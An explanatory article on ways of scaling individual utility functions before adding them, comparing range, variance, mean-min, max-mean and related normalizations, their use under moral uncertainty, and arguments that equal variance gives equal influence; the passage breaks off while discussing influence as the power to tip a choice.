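# Variance normalization, equal-gains rules and other ways of scaling utilities for aggregation

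## Why utilities need a common scale before they can be added

In welfare economics and moral philosophy, a normalization is a rule that puts several people's utility functions on one scale, so that it makes sense to add them. A utility function represents one person's preferences with numbers, giving higher numbers to the options that person prefers. Ranking policies by their total benefit to a group requires a normalization, or some other source of comparisons between people, because preferences alone show how a person's own options compare with one another, but not how that person's gain compares with a neighbour's loss.

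### From gambles to numbers

A ranking of options doesn't determine how far apart their utilities are. If someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent that ranking, but so do 1,000, 1 and 0. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), use these three cities to explain how gambles can measure the relative distances, a method due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The traveller is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until the traveller is indifferent. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, and Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok's utility equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the average of the prizes' utilities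 weighted by their probabilities, or 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The method assumes that people value lotteries at their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences have this form exactly when they meet four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third (transitivity). For any three options, some lottery between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one (continuity). Mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, at the same probability, does not reverse the preference between them (independence). Many people violate independence in a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, so no expected-utility function represents their preferences. Work on normalization mostly sets this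 problem aside.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the traveller's utilities was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is instead assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the new function u′ equals 4u + 1. In general, if u represents someone's preferences over gambles, then so does au + b for any positive number a and any constant b, and no other function does. Changing u to au + b is called a positive affine transformation, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. These transformations preserve ratios of differences, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff under both u and u′.

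Two travellers may agree on all of this, including the 3/4, and still differ in a way that no choice between gambles would reveal. Steele and Stefánsson point out that Cardiff may be a dream come true for one of them and only the least bad option for the other.

### Scale factors and the sum

To combine n people's utilities, multiply each person's function by a positive number, the scale factor, and add:

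W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)

The comparison between options x and y then depends on the difference

W(x) − W(y) = a₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + … + aₙ[uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)]

Add a constant to all of the first person's utilities and it turns up in both u₁(x) and u₁(y), so it cancels. A scale factor does not cancel. This is why Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, holds that a utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum, must compare differences in utility between people but need not measure everyone from comparable zero points. John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off, in its utility version, has the opposite requirement, since one must know who is worst off. (The cancelling works for a fixed group of people. If one option brings more people into existence than another, each extra person brings an extra constant, and the zeros matter after all.)

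Suppose a town can build a library or a pool, and two residents, Ann and Ben, have these utilities:

| | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 5 |
| Sum with Ben's numbers doubled | 7 | 8 |

The library wins on the original numbers, but the pool wins if Ben's numbers are doubled, even though the doubled numbers represent the same preferences. Adding 100 to both of Ben's numbers would not change the winner. On the original numbers, Ann gains 3 from having the library instead of the pool, and Ben gains 2 from having the pool instead of the library, so the library wins as long as Ben's scale factor is less than one and a half times Ann's. The result therefore depends on the ratio of their scale factors, which their preferences do not determine.

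Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, the best-known argument for adding utilities, does not fix the scale factors. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person and a further ranking by how good they are overall. Suppose all these rankings satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory. Suppose also that a lottery at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is strictly better for someone. Then there is a choice of utility functions, one for each person, whose sum represents the overall ranking. Greaves notes that the sum of a different and equally valid set of functions will in general give a different ranking. Conversely, any positive scale factors produce an overall ranking that meets the theorem's conditions, so the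 ranking with the library first and the ranking with the pool first both meet them.

### Scaling by the range

A rule that derives scale factors from the utility functions themselves has to pick some feature of each function and set it equal for everyone. It must compute that feature over a list of options, called the reference set, which may contain only the options currently available or every option the chooser might ever face. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) uses the set of all policies (complete plans of action) that an agent could follow, and assigns each policy the expected utility of following it.

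Some features, such as an average or a variance, also need weights for the options in the set, called the reference measure. Equal weights are the simplest choice for a finite set. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who favour equalizing variance, instead take the weights from the decision-maker's prior beliefs about which options will arise, held before any evidence comes in. They think current beliefs would make a poor measure because the scale would shift each time the decision-maker learned something.

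Range normalization, also known as the zero-one rule, is the oldest and plainest of these rules, and it needs a reference set but no measure. It gives each person's worst option the value 0 and the best option the value 1:

û(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

Replacing u with au + b does not change û, because b cancels within the numerator and within the denominator, and a then cancels between them. Every function that represents the same preferences therefore gives the same û. If a person is indifferent between all the options, their range is zero and the formula divides by zero. The usual remedy is to leave that person's function unscaled, since it cannot affect the ranking.

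Range normalization always gives a tie when two people disagree about which of two options is better, so suppose the town has a third option, a car park, that both residents put at 0. Ann's range is 5 and Ben's is 3. Ann's normalized utilities are 1 for the library and 0.4 for the pool, and Ben's are 1/3 and 1, so the pool wins by 1.4 to about 1.33. Now suppose Ben hates the car park and puts it at −7. His range grows to 10 and his normalized utilities become 0.8 for the library and 1 for the pool. The library now wins by 1.8 to 1.4, even though both residents' original utilities for the library and the pool are the same as before.

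Some oddity of this kind is unavoidable. *Social Choice Theory* (List, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes Amartya Sen's 1970 result about rules whose rankings stay the same when each person's utility function separately undergoes a positive affine transformation. With more than two options, no such rule can meet all five of these demands: it works for every combination of utility functions, it yields a complete and transitive ranking, it follows unanimous strict preferences, it lets no single person dictate, and it ranks any two options by people's utilities for those two alone. Range normalization gives up the last demand. If differences in utility are comparable between people, the utilitarian sum meets all five. Normalization is a way to make such comparisons when they aren't given, but it lets other options affect how two options are ranked.

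### Moral theories in place of people

The same problem arises for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. This person has a credence in each theory, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and each theory assigns every option a choice-worthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. A popular proposal is to choose the option with the highest expected choice-worthiness, which is the sum of its choice-worthiness on each theory multiplied by the credence in that theory. This is the same weighted sum as before, with theories in place of people, choice-worthiness in place of utility, and credences in place of equal weights. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), observe that the arbitrariness carries over. If a theory's ranking of options and lotteries meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, its choice-worthiness function is fixed only up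 to a positive affine transformation.

A theory's influence therefore depends on its scale factor as well as its credence. A credence of 0.1 with a scale factor of 9 has the same effect as a credence of 0.9 with a scale factor of 1. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate this with total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by wellbeing per head. If the two theories are scaled to have equal stakes in a world with one inhabitant, then in a world of billions the stakes are huge for the total view and tiny for the average view. The total view then decides almost every choice that affects population size, even for someone who thinks it very probably false. If the stakes are instead set equal in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view decides almost everything.

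A case on which two theories agree is not enough to set a common unit, because different cases can give different units. *Moral Uncertainty* gives an example. Utilitarianism counts extra years of good life equally for everyone, while prioritarianism gives more weight to people who have had less. Suppose the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length, and a drug would give each of two people nine more years. Both theories agree that treating both people is exactly twice as good as treating one, so let the value of treating one more person be the shared unit. If the patients are 16, that value is 25 − 16 = 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If they are 64, the value is still 9 for the utilitarian but √73 − √64, about 0.54, for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nearly 17 utilitarian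 ones. (The book rounds 0.54 to 0.5 and gets 18.)

Ted Lockhart, who wrote one of the first modern books on moral uncertainty, proposed range normalization to put theories on a common scale. In each decision, every theory's best option gets the same rightness score, and every theory's worst option gets the same lower score.

### What a normalization claims

Someone who sets everybody's range to 1 may mean any of three things by it, which MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish.

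The boldest of these is the factual claim that the distance between best and worst is the same for everyone. Harsanyi gives grounds for thinking that there are facts about how different people's utilities compare. When a person with a spare concert ticket asks which friend would enjoy it most, the question seems meaningful. Harsanyi supposes that people's utility functions differ because of their genes, education and experience, and that the same psychological laws determine everyone's level of utility from their circumstances and characteristics. We know these laws poorly and will often misjudge, especially with people of very different backgrounds, but the possibility of error does not make a judgement meaningless. This defence of comparisons does little to support range normalization, however. If there are facts about how strongly people feel, then one person may find no option especially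 good or bad while another finds some wonderful and others torture, and a rule that gives both the same range misrepresents them.

Alternatively, the rule may be about fairness. One can accept that a person with enormously strong preferences (a "utility monster") has more at stake than anyone else, and still refuse to let that person decide everything. Equal ranges then give people equal standing without implying that they feel equally strongly. But the fairness of equal ranges is open to question. List, drawing on Daniel Hausman, doubts that a modest person content with cheap food should count as no better off than someone whom only caviar satisfies, merely because each has what they most want. The appeal to fairness is weaker still for moral theories, since it is hard to see how anyone could wrong a theory. The remaining worry is that, without equal ranges, a theory with tiny credence and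 enormous stakes would determine every choice.

The most cautious reading of a scaling rule is that it is a convention for making decisions when there is no fact about how the scales compare. In range voting, for example, each voter scores the candidates from, say, 0 to 10 and the highest total wins, without anyone having to assume that one voter's 10 feels like another's. *Moral Uncertainty* interprets Lockhart's rule this way because he wrote that the extremes "should be considered" equal, not that they are equal.

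An objection to one reading of a scaling rule often doesn't apply to the others. For example, some people feel more strongly than others, which refutes equal ranges as a claim about feeling, but a town clerk can count range votes without taking that difference into account.

### Scaling each person alone, or everyone at once

Armstrong also distinguishes individual from collective normalizations. Under an individual rule, each person's scale factor depends only on that person's utilities. Range normalization is individual, so Ann's factor is one fifth whatever Ben wants, and it stays one fifth if a third resident moves in. Under a collective rule, each factor may depend on everyone's utility functions, and on their credences where there are any. The bargaining solutions of John Nash and of Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky are collective. They pick an outcome directly, but if lotteries between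 options count as options, any outcome that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off has the highest weighted sum of utilities for some set of scale factors. Choosing such an outcome therefore amounts to choosing scale factors based on everyone's preferences.

Armstrong notes that either kind can reward lying unless it makes one party a dictator. In the town's vote, with the car park at 0 for both residents, the pool beats the library by 1.4 to 1.33. If Ann pretends to value the pool no more than the car park, her normalized utility for it falls from 0.4 to 0, the pool's total drops to 1, and the library she prefers wins.

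## Variance normalization and its close relatives

Range normalization uses only two numbers from each person's utility function, the highest and the lowest. So Ann's scale factor stays at one fifth wherever she puts the pool between the car park and the library. Five other rules set the scale with an average, either of the person's utilities or of the distances between them, so the options in the middle also affect the scale.

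To state these rules, let p(x) be the weight of option x in the reference measure, with all the weights adding up to 1. A person's average utility is then

m = Σ p(x)u(x)

where Σ stands for a sum over all the options. Constants cancel when we compare totals, so each rule only has to supply a divisor for each person's utilities, and the scale factor is 1 over that divisor. For range normalization the divisor is max u − min u.

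### Two counterexamples to the zero-one rule

Mean-min and max-mean normalization both began as objections to the zero-one rule. Sen, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), doubted that the rule was fair, partly because other systems are just as symmetrical. One could give the worst option 0 and scale the rest so that each person's utilities add up to 1. With n equally weighted options, a person's utilities above the worst add up to n times the gap between the average and the worst. As MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord note, Sen's system therefore amounts to equalizing that gap, provided everyone's function covers the same number of options. The divisor for mean-min normalization is

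m − min u

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, made a similar complaint about Lockhart's use of the zero-one rule for moral theories. He asked why one should equalize the maximum and the minimum and not, say, the maximum and the mean. His alternative has the divisor

max u − m

Sen and Sepielli used their alternatives to show that the zero-one rule was arbitrary, and neither was recommending his alternative. Lockhart had anticipated the charge of arbitrariness, and compared his principle to counting every qualified voter's vote equally in a democracy, however strongly the voters feel. But that comparison only supports giving theories equal influence in some sense, and someone who equalizes theories' best and average values could appeal to it too.

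Daniel Hausman claimed in 1995 that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare people's utilities if utility represents strength of preference. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that there are clearly other ways. They show that other formulas are available, but it takes a further argument to show that any of them measures strength of preference better than the zero-one rule.

### Variance, mean difference and median deviation

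Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for equalizing variance in a manuscript, *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013). MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, his doctoral thesis, applied the rule to moral theories under the name "variance voting" and credited Cotton-Barratt with the proofs behind it. The two of them then defended it with Toby Ord in their 2020 paper. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

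σ² = Σ p(x)[u(x) − m]²

Variance normalization divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance. *Comparing Utilities*, Demski's guide to ways of combining utility functions, describes the rule as dividing by the variance itself, but that would not be a normalization. Multiplying someone's utilities by 10 leaves their preferences unchanged but multiplies the variance by 100, so dividing by the variance would make the scaled utilities a tenth as large.

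The 2020 paper adds two rules that measure spread without squaring. Mean-difference normalization divides by the average gap between two options drawn independently at random:

Σ Σ p(x)p(y)|u(x) − u(y)|

Variance is also an average over pairs, since σ² equals half of Σ Σ p(x)p(y)[u(x) − u(y)]². Squaring gives large gaps more weight.

Median-deviation normalization divides by the average distance from the median, which is a utility level with at most half the weight above it and at most half below:

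Σ p(x)|u(x) − median u|

MacAskill's thesis had already briefly mentioned both ideas as possible rivals to the rules it discussed. The 2020 paper singles them out because each, like variance and range, follows from some precise version of the requirement that theories have equal influence.

All five divisors are zero for a person who is indifferent between all the options. As with range normalization, the remedy is to leave that person's utility function unscaled. Everyone else has full influence under all of these rules, however weak their preferences. If someone's utilities are a thousand times smaller, so is the divisor, and the scaled utilities are the same.

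The weights must also be positive. If an option has weight zero, a person who cares only about that option has zero variance without being indifferent.

Weights make it possible to scale some functions that have no finite range. *Moral Uncertainty* counts this as an advantage of variance over Lockhart's rule. Suppose a theory assigns utilities 1, 2, 3 and so on without end to options with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Its range is infinite, but its mean and variance are both 2. Variance can't scale every such function, though. If the utilities double each time the weights halve, even the mean is infinite.

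### One choice under six rules

Suppose Ann and Ben, whose wishes count equally, must choose one of five equally weighted options, a to e. Ann values a at 10 and the rest at 0. Ben values b and c at 10 each and the rest at 0. Ann's average is 2 and Ben's is 4.

For Ann, one option lies 8 above her average and four lie 2 below it, so her variance is (64 + 4 × 4)/5 = 16 and her standard deviation is 4. For Ben, two options lie 6 above his average and three lie 4 below it, so his variance is (2 × 36 + 3 × 16)/5 = 24 and his standard deviation is about 4.90. Variance normalization turns Ann's gap of 10 into 10/4 = 2.5 and Ben's into 10/4.90, or about 2.04. Option a has Ann's scaled gap as its total, while b and c each have Ben's, so a wins. The other rules give these results:

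| Rule | Ann's divisor | Ben's divisor | Ann's scaled gap | Ben's scaled gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | a, b and c tie |
| Variance | 4 | 4.90 | 2.5 | 2.04 | a |
| Mean difference | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.13 | 2.08 | a |
| Median deviation | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | a |
| Mean-min | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | a |
| Max-mean | 8 | 6 | 1.25 | 1.67 | b or c |

Gaps can't be compared across rows, because each rule has its own unit. Only the ratio of Ann's gap to Ben's within a row affects the choice. That ratio is about 1.22 under variance, 1.5 under mean difference and 2 under median deviation and mean-min. So if another resident with Ben's tastes joined the vote, b and c would beat a under variance and mean difference, but only tie with it under median deviation and mean-min.

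The mean-min result is easy to follow in Sen's version, where each person has one unit of utility to spread over the options. Ann puts all of hers on a, while Ben splits his between b and c. Median deviation gives the same numbers here because the median option is also a worst option for both of them. The two rules differ if Ben also values d at 10. His median is then 10 and his average is 6, so his median deviation is 4, the same as his max-mean gap, while his mean-min gap is 6.

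Max-mean is the only rule that favours Ben. It divides each person's utilities by the difference between their maximum and mean utility. Ben's mean is 4, which is 6 below his maximum, while Ann's mean is 8 below hers. Ben therefore has the smaller divisor and the larger scaled gap.

### Standard scores and exaggeration

Variance normalization is the same operation that statisticians use to compute standard scores, or z-scores:

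z(x) = (u(x) − m) / σ

A z-score is the number of standard deviations a value lies above or below the average. Ann's z-scores are 2 for a and −0.5 for everything else. Ben's are about 1.22 for b and c and −0.82 for the rest. Option a totals 1.18, b and c total 0.72, and d and e total −1.32. Subtracting the means lowers every total by the same amount, so a leads b by 0.46, as it did with the scaled gaps.

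Teachers can use z-scores to compare marks in mathematics and French, and MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that their rule for moral theories amounts to "compare them via their z-scores". The analogy supports the rule only up to a point. A pupil who is one standard deviation above average in both subjects has done equally well relative to the others who took each test, but has not necessarily learned equal amounts of each. Similarly, Ann's score of 2 for option a shows where a stands among the five options as she values them, but not whether she would be as pleased with a as another person would be with an option they score at 2.

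Demski sees a practical advantage in variance normalization because it can discourage people from misreporting their utilities. If a group scales reported utilities by range, he believes the best strategy in the extreme case is to pick a threshold and report 1 for everything above it and 0 for everything below. Under variance normalization, pushing reports to the extremes raises their variance, which shrinks the scaled numbers. Demski writes that nobody gains by misreporting if everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes.

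Someone who knows the other people's utilities can still gain by misreporting their own. Suppose Ben pretends to hate a and reports it at −10. His standard deviation rises to about 7.48, and his scaled utility for b and c falls from 2.04 to 1.34. But a's total also falls by 1.34, from 2.5 to 1.16, so b and c win. Under range normalization, the same lie would leave the three-way tie unchanged. Demski came to think that range normalization was probably better in practice after the voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned him that voters' beliefs about outcomes differ widely. He adds that he did not fully understand Quinn's reasoning, so this is fairly weak evidence against variance normalization.

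### Turning a utility function upside down

If Cara wants exactly the opposite of what Ann wants, it seems their preferences should cancel. Suppose Cara's utility is −10 for a and 0 for everything else. Under range, variance, mean-difference and median-deviation normalization, she has the same divisor as Ann, because reversing the signs leaves every distance between options unchanged. The two functions then add up to zero for every option, so all five tie.

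Max-mean and mean-min normalization fail this test. Reversing a function turns its best option into its worst, so Cara's max-mean gap equals Ann's mean-min gap, and vice versa. Under max-mean, Ann's divisor is 8 and Cara's is 2, so option a gets 1.25 from Ann and −5 from Cara, and comes last. Under mean-min, they swap divisors and option a comes first with 5 − 1.25 = 3.75. In general, max-mean favours people who want to avoid a few very bad options, and mean-min favours people who want to get a few very good ones.

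MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject both rules on this ground. They see no reason to treat rare and extremely good outcomes differently from rare and extremely bad ones. Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, runs the same test but finds max-mean the most appealing of the rules, and his reason for liking it is also a reason to treat the two kinds of outcome differently.

### The best policy and a random one

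Armstrong's options are policies. The mean is the utility a person can expect if someone picks a policy at random, and the maximum is the utility they can expect from the best policy. In his view, the purpose of an agent with a single utility function is to move the outcome from random to best. Max-mean normalization therefore makes full control equally valuable to everyone. It also equalizes what people would gain by learning their own preferences if they started out knowing nothing about them and had to choose at random.

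On this reading, there is no reason to expect Ann and Cara to have the same divisor. A random choice avoids *a* four times out of five, so it takes Cara 80 per cent of the way from her worst outcome to her best, but Ann only 20 per cent. Cara therefore has less to gain from control, and the rule has to multiply her utilities by more to make the gains equal. Ann could reasonably object that Cara's scale factor is four times hers only because Cara would do fairly well out of a random choice. Armstrong's reading explains the asymmetry, but it does not show that a fair rule should equalize gains from control.

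He finds the other two rules based on extremes harder to interpret. Mean-min measures the distance from complete disaster to a random policy, which he does not consider meaningful. Range measures the distance from dystopia to utopia. He doubts that the dystopia should matter and suspects that counting it leaves a utility function open to extortion. Still, he concludes that range has the best formal properties.

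Max-mean is still partly open to the worry about dystopia, because terrible options pull down the average. Suppose Ben comes to hate d as much as he hated the car park, and rates it −10. His average falls to 2 and his divisor rises from 6 to 8. His scaled gap then drops to 1.25, equal to Ann's, so b and c lose their lead even though nobody would have chosen d.

The random policy is itself questionable, since few decisions would otherwise be made by picking uniformly at random from all available policies. A reader who replied to Armstrong suggested drawing a moral theory at random and taking the policy it prefers. In the example of Ann and Ben, policy a then gets a weight of 1/2, and b and c get 1/4 each if Ben tosses a coin to choose between his two favourites. Ann and Ben then both have an average utility of 5, and all six rules produce a tie. However, Ann's scale factor now depends on what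 Ben likes, so the rules no longer scale each person's utilities independently.

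## Two arguments that equal variance gives equal influence

Lockhart's comparison with voting fits several rules, so choosing between them requires a definition of equal influence precise enough to rule some of them out. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give two definitions. Under the first, a utility function's influence is its distance from complete indifference. Under the second, it is how much a little extra weight on the function would change the choice. Each definition has several versions, and variance normalization is the only rule that follows from some version of each.

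### The principle of equal say

The principle of equal say is that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's choices. *Moral Uncertainty* adds that a theory's influence over a wide variety of choices should be proportional to its credence. When the principle is applied to people instead of theories, each person's weight takes the place of credence, and everyone usually has the same weight.

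The aim is neutrality between theories. If someone is very confident in a theory, then a method for deciding under moral uncertainty should not generally recommend options that are very bad according to that theory, whichever theory it is. An arbitrary choice of unit can break this requirement, as average and total utilitarianism showed. MacAskill's thesis has a further example with the same two theories, which he credits to Ord:

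| Option | People | Average wellbeing | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | N | 100 | 100N |
| B | 10N | 99 | 990N |
| C | 1,000N | 1 | 1,000N |

B has 99 per cent of the highest average and 99 per cent of the highest total, so it looks like the natural compromise for someone with equal credence in the two theories, whatever N is. If one unit of average wellbeing counts as much as M units of total wellbeing, B beats A when 99M + 990N is more than 100M + 100N, which requires M to be below 890N. B beats C when 99M + 990N is more than M + 1,000N, which requires M to be above about 0.102N. So M must be below 890 if N is 1, and above about 1,020 if N is 10,000, and no exchange rate produces the compromise in both cases. (The thesis compares N = 1 with N = 1,000, but its arithmetic contains slips, and M = 500 works for both.) With a fixed scale, then, equal say can at most mean equal influence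 on average over many choices, not in every single choice.

The other motive is to avoid fanaticism, where a theory with tiny credence determines what someone should do because its stakes are enormous. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine someone who is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001 per cent to a theory on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories agree on the value of saving a life, the small credence makes a lie as bad, in expectation, as losing 10⁹⁴ lives, so this person should refuse to lie even to save billions of people.

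Sepielli objected that one cannot be unfair to a theory. Someone might be "unfair" to Kantianism by finding it less credible than they should, but nobody wrongs Kantianism when other theories outweigh it in a calculation. If a choice has low stakes according to a theory, the calculation should reflect that.

The reply depends on what the normalization is for. If it is meant to describe how theories really compare, the three authors disagree about whether equal say is relevant. If there is no fact about how two theories compare, it makes no sense to say that one has lower stakes in general, so the objection loses its premise. The person still needs some scale to choose, and equal say provides one that doesn't favour either theory. The authors add that even someone who believes in real comparisons might override them to avoid fanaticism.

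The reply is stronger when there are no real comparisons between the theories for rescaling to override. In the lying example, the huge stakes follow from the assumption that a life has equal value under both theories. If that assumption is correct, rescaling treats the stakes under the stricter theory as much smaller than they are. One might still rescale because the alternative is hard to accept, but that is a different reason from neutrality.

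The objection doesn't apply to people, because a person can be wronged. But the principle alone doesn't select a rule. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) uses the phrase "equal say" for a system in which each voter has one unit of utility to spread over the alternatives. Sen described the same system, which leads to mean-min normalization. Getting from equal say to variance requires first defining influence.

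### Influence as distance from indifference

A person who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on which total is highest. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose measuring a person's influence by how far their utilities are from indifference. They imagine that everyone starts out indifferent and can move the same distance away. Someone who values one option at 2 and the rest at 0 has moved twice as far as someone who values the same option at 1 and the rest at 0. Someone who values two options at 1 and the rest at 0 has also moved further than someone who values only one at 1, but how much further depends on how we measure distance.

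With n options, a utility function is a list of n numbers, so it can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. The functions that give every option the same utility c are the points (c, c, …, c), which form a straight line. A person's influence is then the distance from their point to this line.

Take ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance first. Let the utilities be u₁ to uₙ, with average m. The squared distance to (c, c, …, c) is

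Σ(uᵢ − c)² = Σ(uᵢ − m)² + n(m − c)²

To see why, write uᵢ − c as (uᵢ − m) + (m − c) and multiply out. The cross terms add up to zero because the deviations from an average always do. Only the last term depends on c, and it is smallest when c = m. So the nearest indifferent function gives every option the person's average utility, and the distance to it is

√Σ(uᵢ − m)² = √n × σ

where σ is the standard deviation. If everyone's function covers the same n options, equal distances therefore mean equal standard deviations, and so equal variances.

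The authors illustrate this with three theories and two options:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | −4 | 3 | 4 |
| Option B | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | −1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Distance from indifference | 3.54 | 0.71 | 2.12 |

For T1, both options lie 2.5 from the average, so the distance is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.54. Dividing each theory's utilities by its standard deviation makes the gap between A and B equal to 2 on all three theories. B is better on T1 and T2 and A is better on T3, so B wins if the theories have equal credence. The example shows how the distances work, but it can't test variance against its rivals, because every rule in the previous section makes the gaps equal when there are two equally weighted options.

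The proof in the appendix treats the distance as equal to the standard deviation, leaving out the √n. This makes no difference if n is fixed, because every distance is off by the same factor, but it matters if n varies. Suppose half the choices someone faces have two options and half have eight. One theory has a standard deviation of 1 in every two-option choice and is indifferent in every eight-option choice, while a second theory has the opposite pattern. Averaged over all the choices, both have a variance of 1/2, so variance normalization gives them the same scale factor. But when the first theory is not indifferent, its distance from indifference is √2, while the second theory's is √8. Making these distances equal would require halving the second theory's scale factor.

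Giving the options weights that add up to 1 and using the weighted average of the squared differences removes the √n, so the distance equals the standard deviation. The weights have to come from the reference measure, because the geometry does not supply them.

### Three ways to measure the distance

Distance can also be measured as taxicab distance instead of Euclidean distance. Taxicab distance adds up the differences in each coordinate, like the length of a drive through a grid of streets. The distance to (c, c, …, c) is Σ|uᵢ − c|. If more options have utilities above c than below it, raising c slightly shrinks more of these differences than it increases, so a median minimizes the distance. This minimum distance is n times the average distance of the utilities from their median, so equal influence by this measure means median-deviation normalization.

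A third kind of distance counts only the largest difference in any coordinate. The nearest c is then halfway between the best and worst utilities. The distance is half the range, so equal influence means range normalization.

In the earlier example with five options, Ann valued one option at 10 and Ben valued two others at 10, with everything else at 0. Their distances from indifference are:

| Kind of distance | Ann | Ben | Ben's distance ÷ Ann's | Rule it supports |
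|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 8.94 | 10.95 | 1.22 | Variance |
| Taxicab | 10 | 20 | 2 | Median deviation |
| Largest difference | 5 | 5 | 1 | Range |

The ratio in each row shows how many times larger Ann's scale factor must be than Ben's. These three distances belong to an infinite family, whose other members raise the differences to some other power before adding them. No distance in the family produces mean-min or max-mean normalization. But this is weak evidence against them, because turning a utility function upside down never changes its distance from indifference. Cara's preferences are exactly the opposite of Ann's, and someone who thinks the two should have different divisors would reject the use of distance from the start.

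MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord favour Euclidean distance because it is the only measure that treats all directions in the space alike, so that rotating the space leaves every distance unchanged. They accept that this argument is not conclusive. It's hard to see why rotations should matter for influence. A rotation can turn a function with one option far above the rest into a function with two options somewhat less far above the rest. We can assume that these two functions have equal influence only if we already assume that a sum of squares is the right way to compare them, which is the point in dispute.

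In his earlier thesis, MacAskill found both Euclidean and taxicab distance intuitive, and concluded that the argument only narrows the options to variance and median deviation. *Moral Uncertainty* considers only Euclidean distance and presents variance as the only result.

The image of spending credit does not help to choose a distance either. If moving an option's utility twice as far costs twice as much, the total cost is the taxicab distance. To get variance, the cost must grow with the square of the movement. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) describes a system in which people buy votes on a yes-or-no question and pay the square of the number they buy. The price of each further vote rises in proportion to the number already bought, so a voter who cares twice as much buys twice as many. That reason for using squares depends on what a vote can achieve, which distance from indifference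 does not measure.

Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) provide a more rigorous case for Euclidean geometry in *Geometry on the Utility Space*. They treat all the functions that represent the same preferences as a single point, and look for a natural distance between such points that meets two conditions. Relabelling the options should leave all distances unchanged, and the shortest path between two people's preferences should preserve everything they agree on. For example, if Betty gradually brings Alice round to her view along the shortest path, Alice should never change her ranking of two lotteries that both women ranked the same way at the start.

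With four or more options, only one distance that is built up smoothly from small steps meets both demands, up to a choice of unit. It is the distance along the surface of a sphere on which each person's utilities average zero and have squares that add up to 1, so all the utility functions on the sphere have the same variance. The result fails with three options, because a distance based on range-normalized utilities also meets both demands.

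This theorem gives variance normalization less support than it seems to. Durand and colleagues require smoothness, which excludes taxicab distance and similar distances from the start. Their distance also measures how far apart people's preferences are, not how far each person's preferences are from indifference, which they remove from the space. They warn against using the sphere to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

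### Influence as the power to tip a choice

The second definition comes from the theory of voting. A person's voting power is the probability that their vote decides an election, if all the ways that others could vote are equally likely. Theories have credences instead of votes, so MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider the effect of giving a theory a tiny amount of extra credence. The same reasoning applies to giving a person a little extra weight.

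Suppose Ann prefers a to b, but b leads in the existing total. Let S(x) be the total for option x, let u be Ann's utility function, and let p be the extra weight. The new total is (1 − p)S(x) + pu(x). Option a overtakes b if

(1 − p)[S(b) − S(a)] < p[u(a) − u(b)]

When p is small, this happens if b's lead is less than about p times Ann's gap between the two options. The chance of such a narrow lead is roughly proportional to the gap. Suppose p is 0.01 and b's lead is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, where a negative number means that a is ahead. With a gap of 10, Ann can overturn leads of up to about 0.1. The chance of a lead between 0 and 0.1 is 0.1/20, or 1 in 200. With a gap of 20, her chance of overturning b's lead would be 1 in 100.

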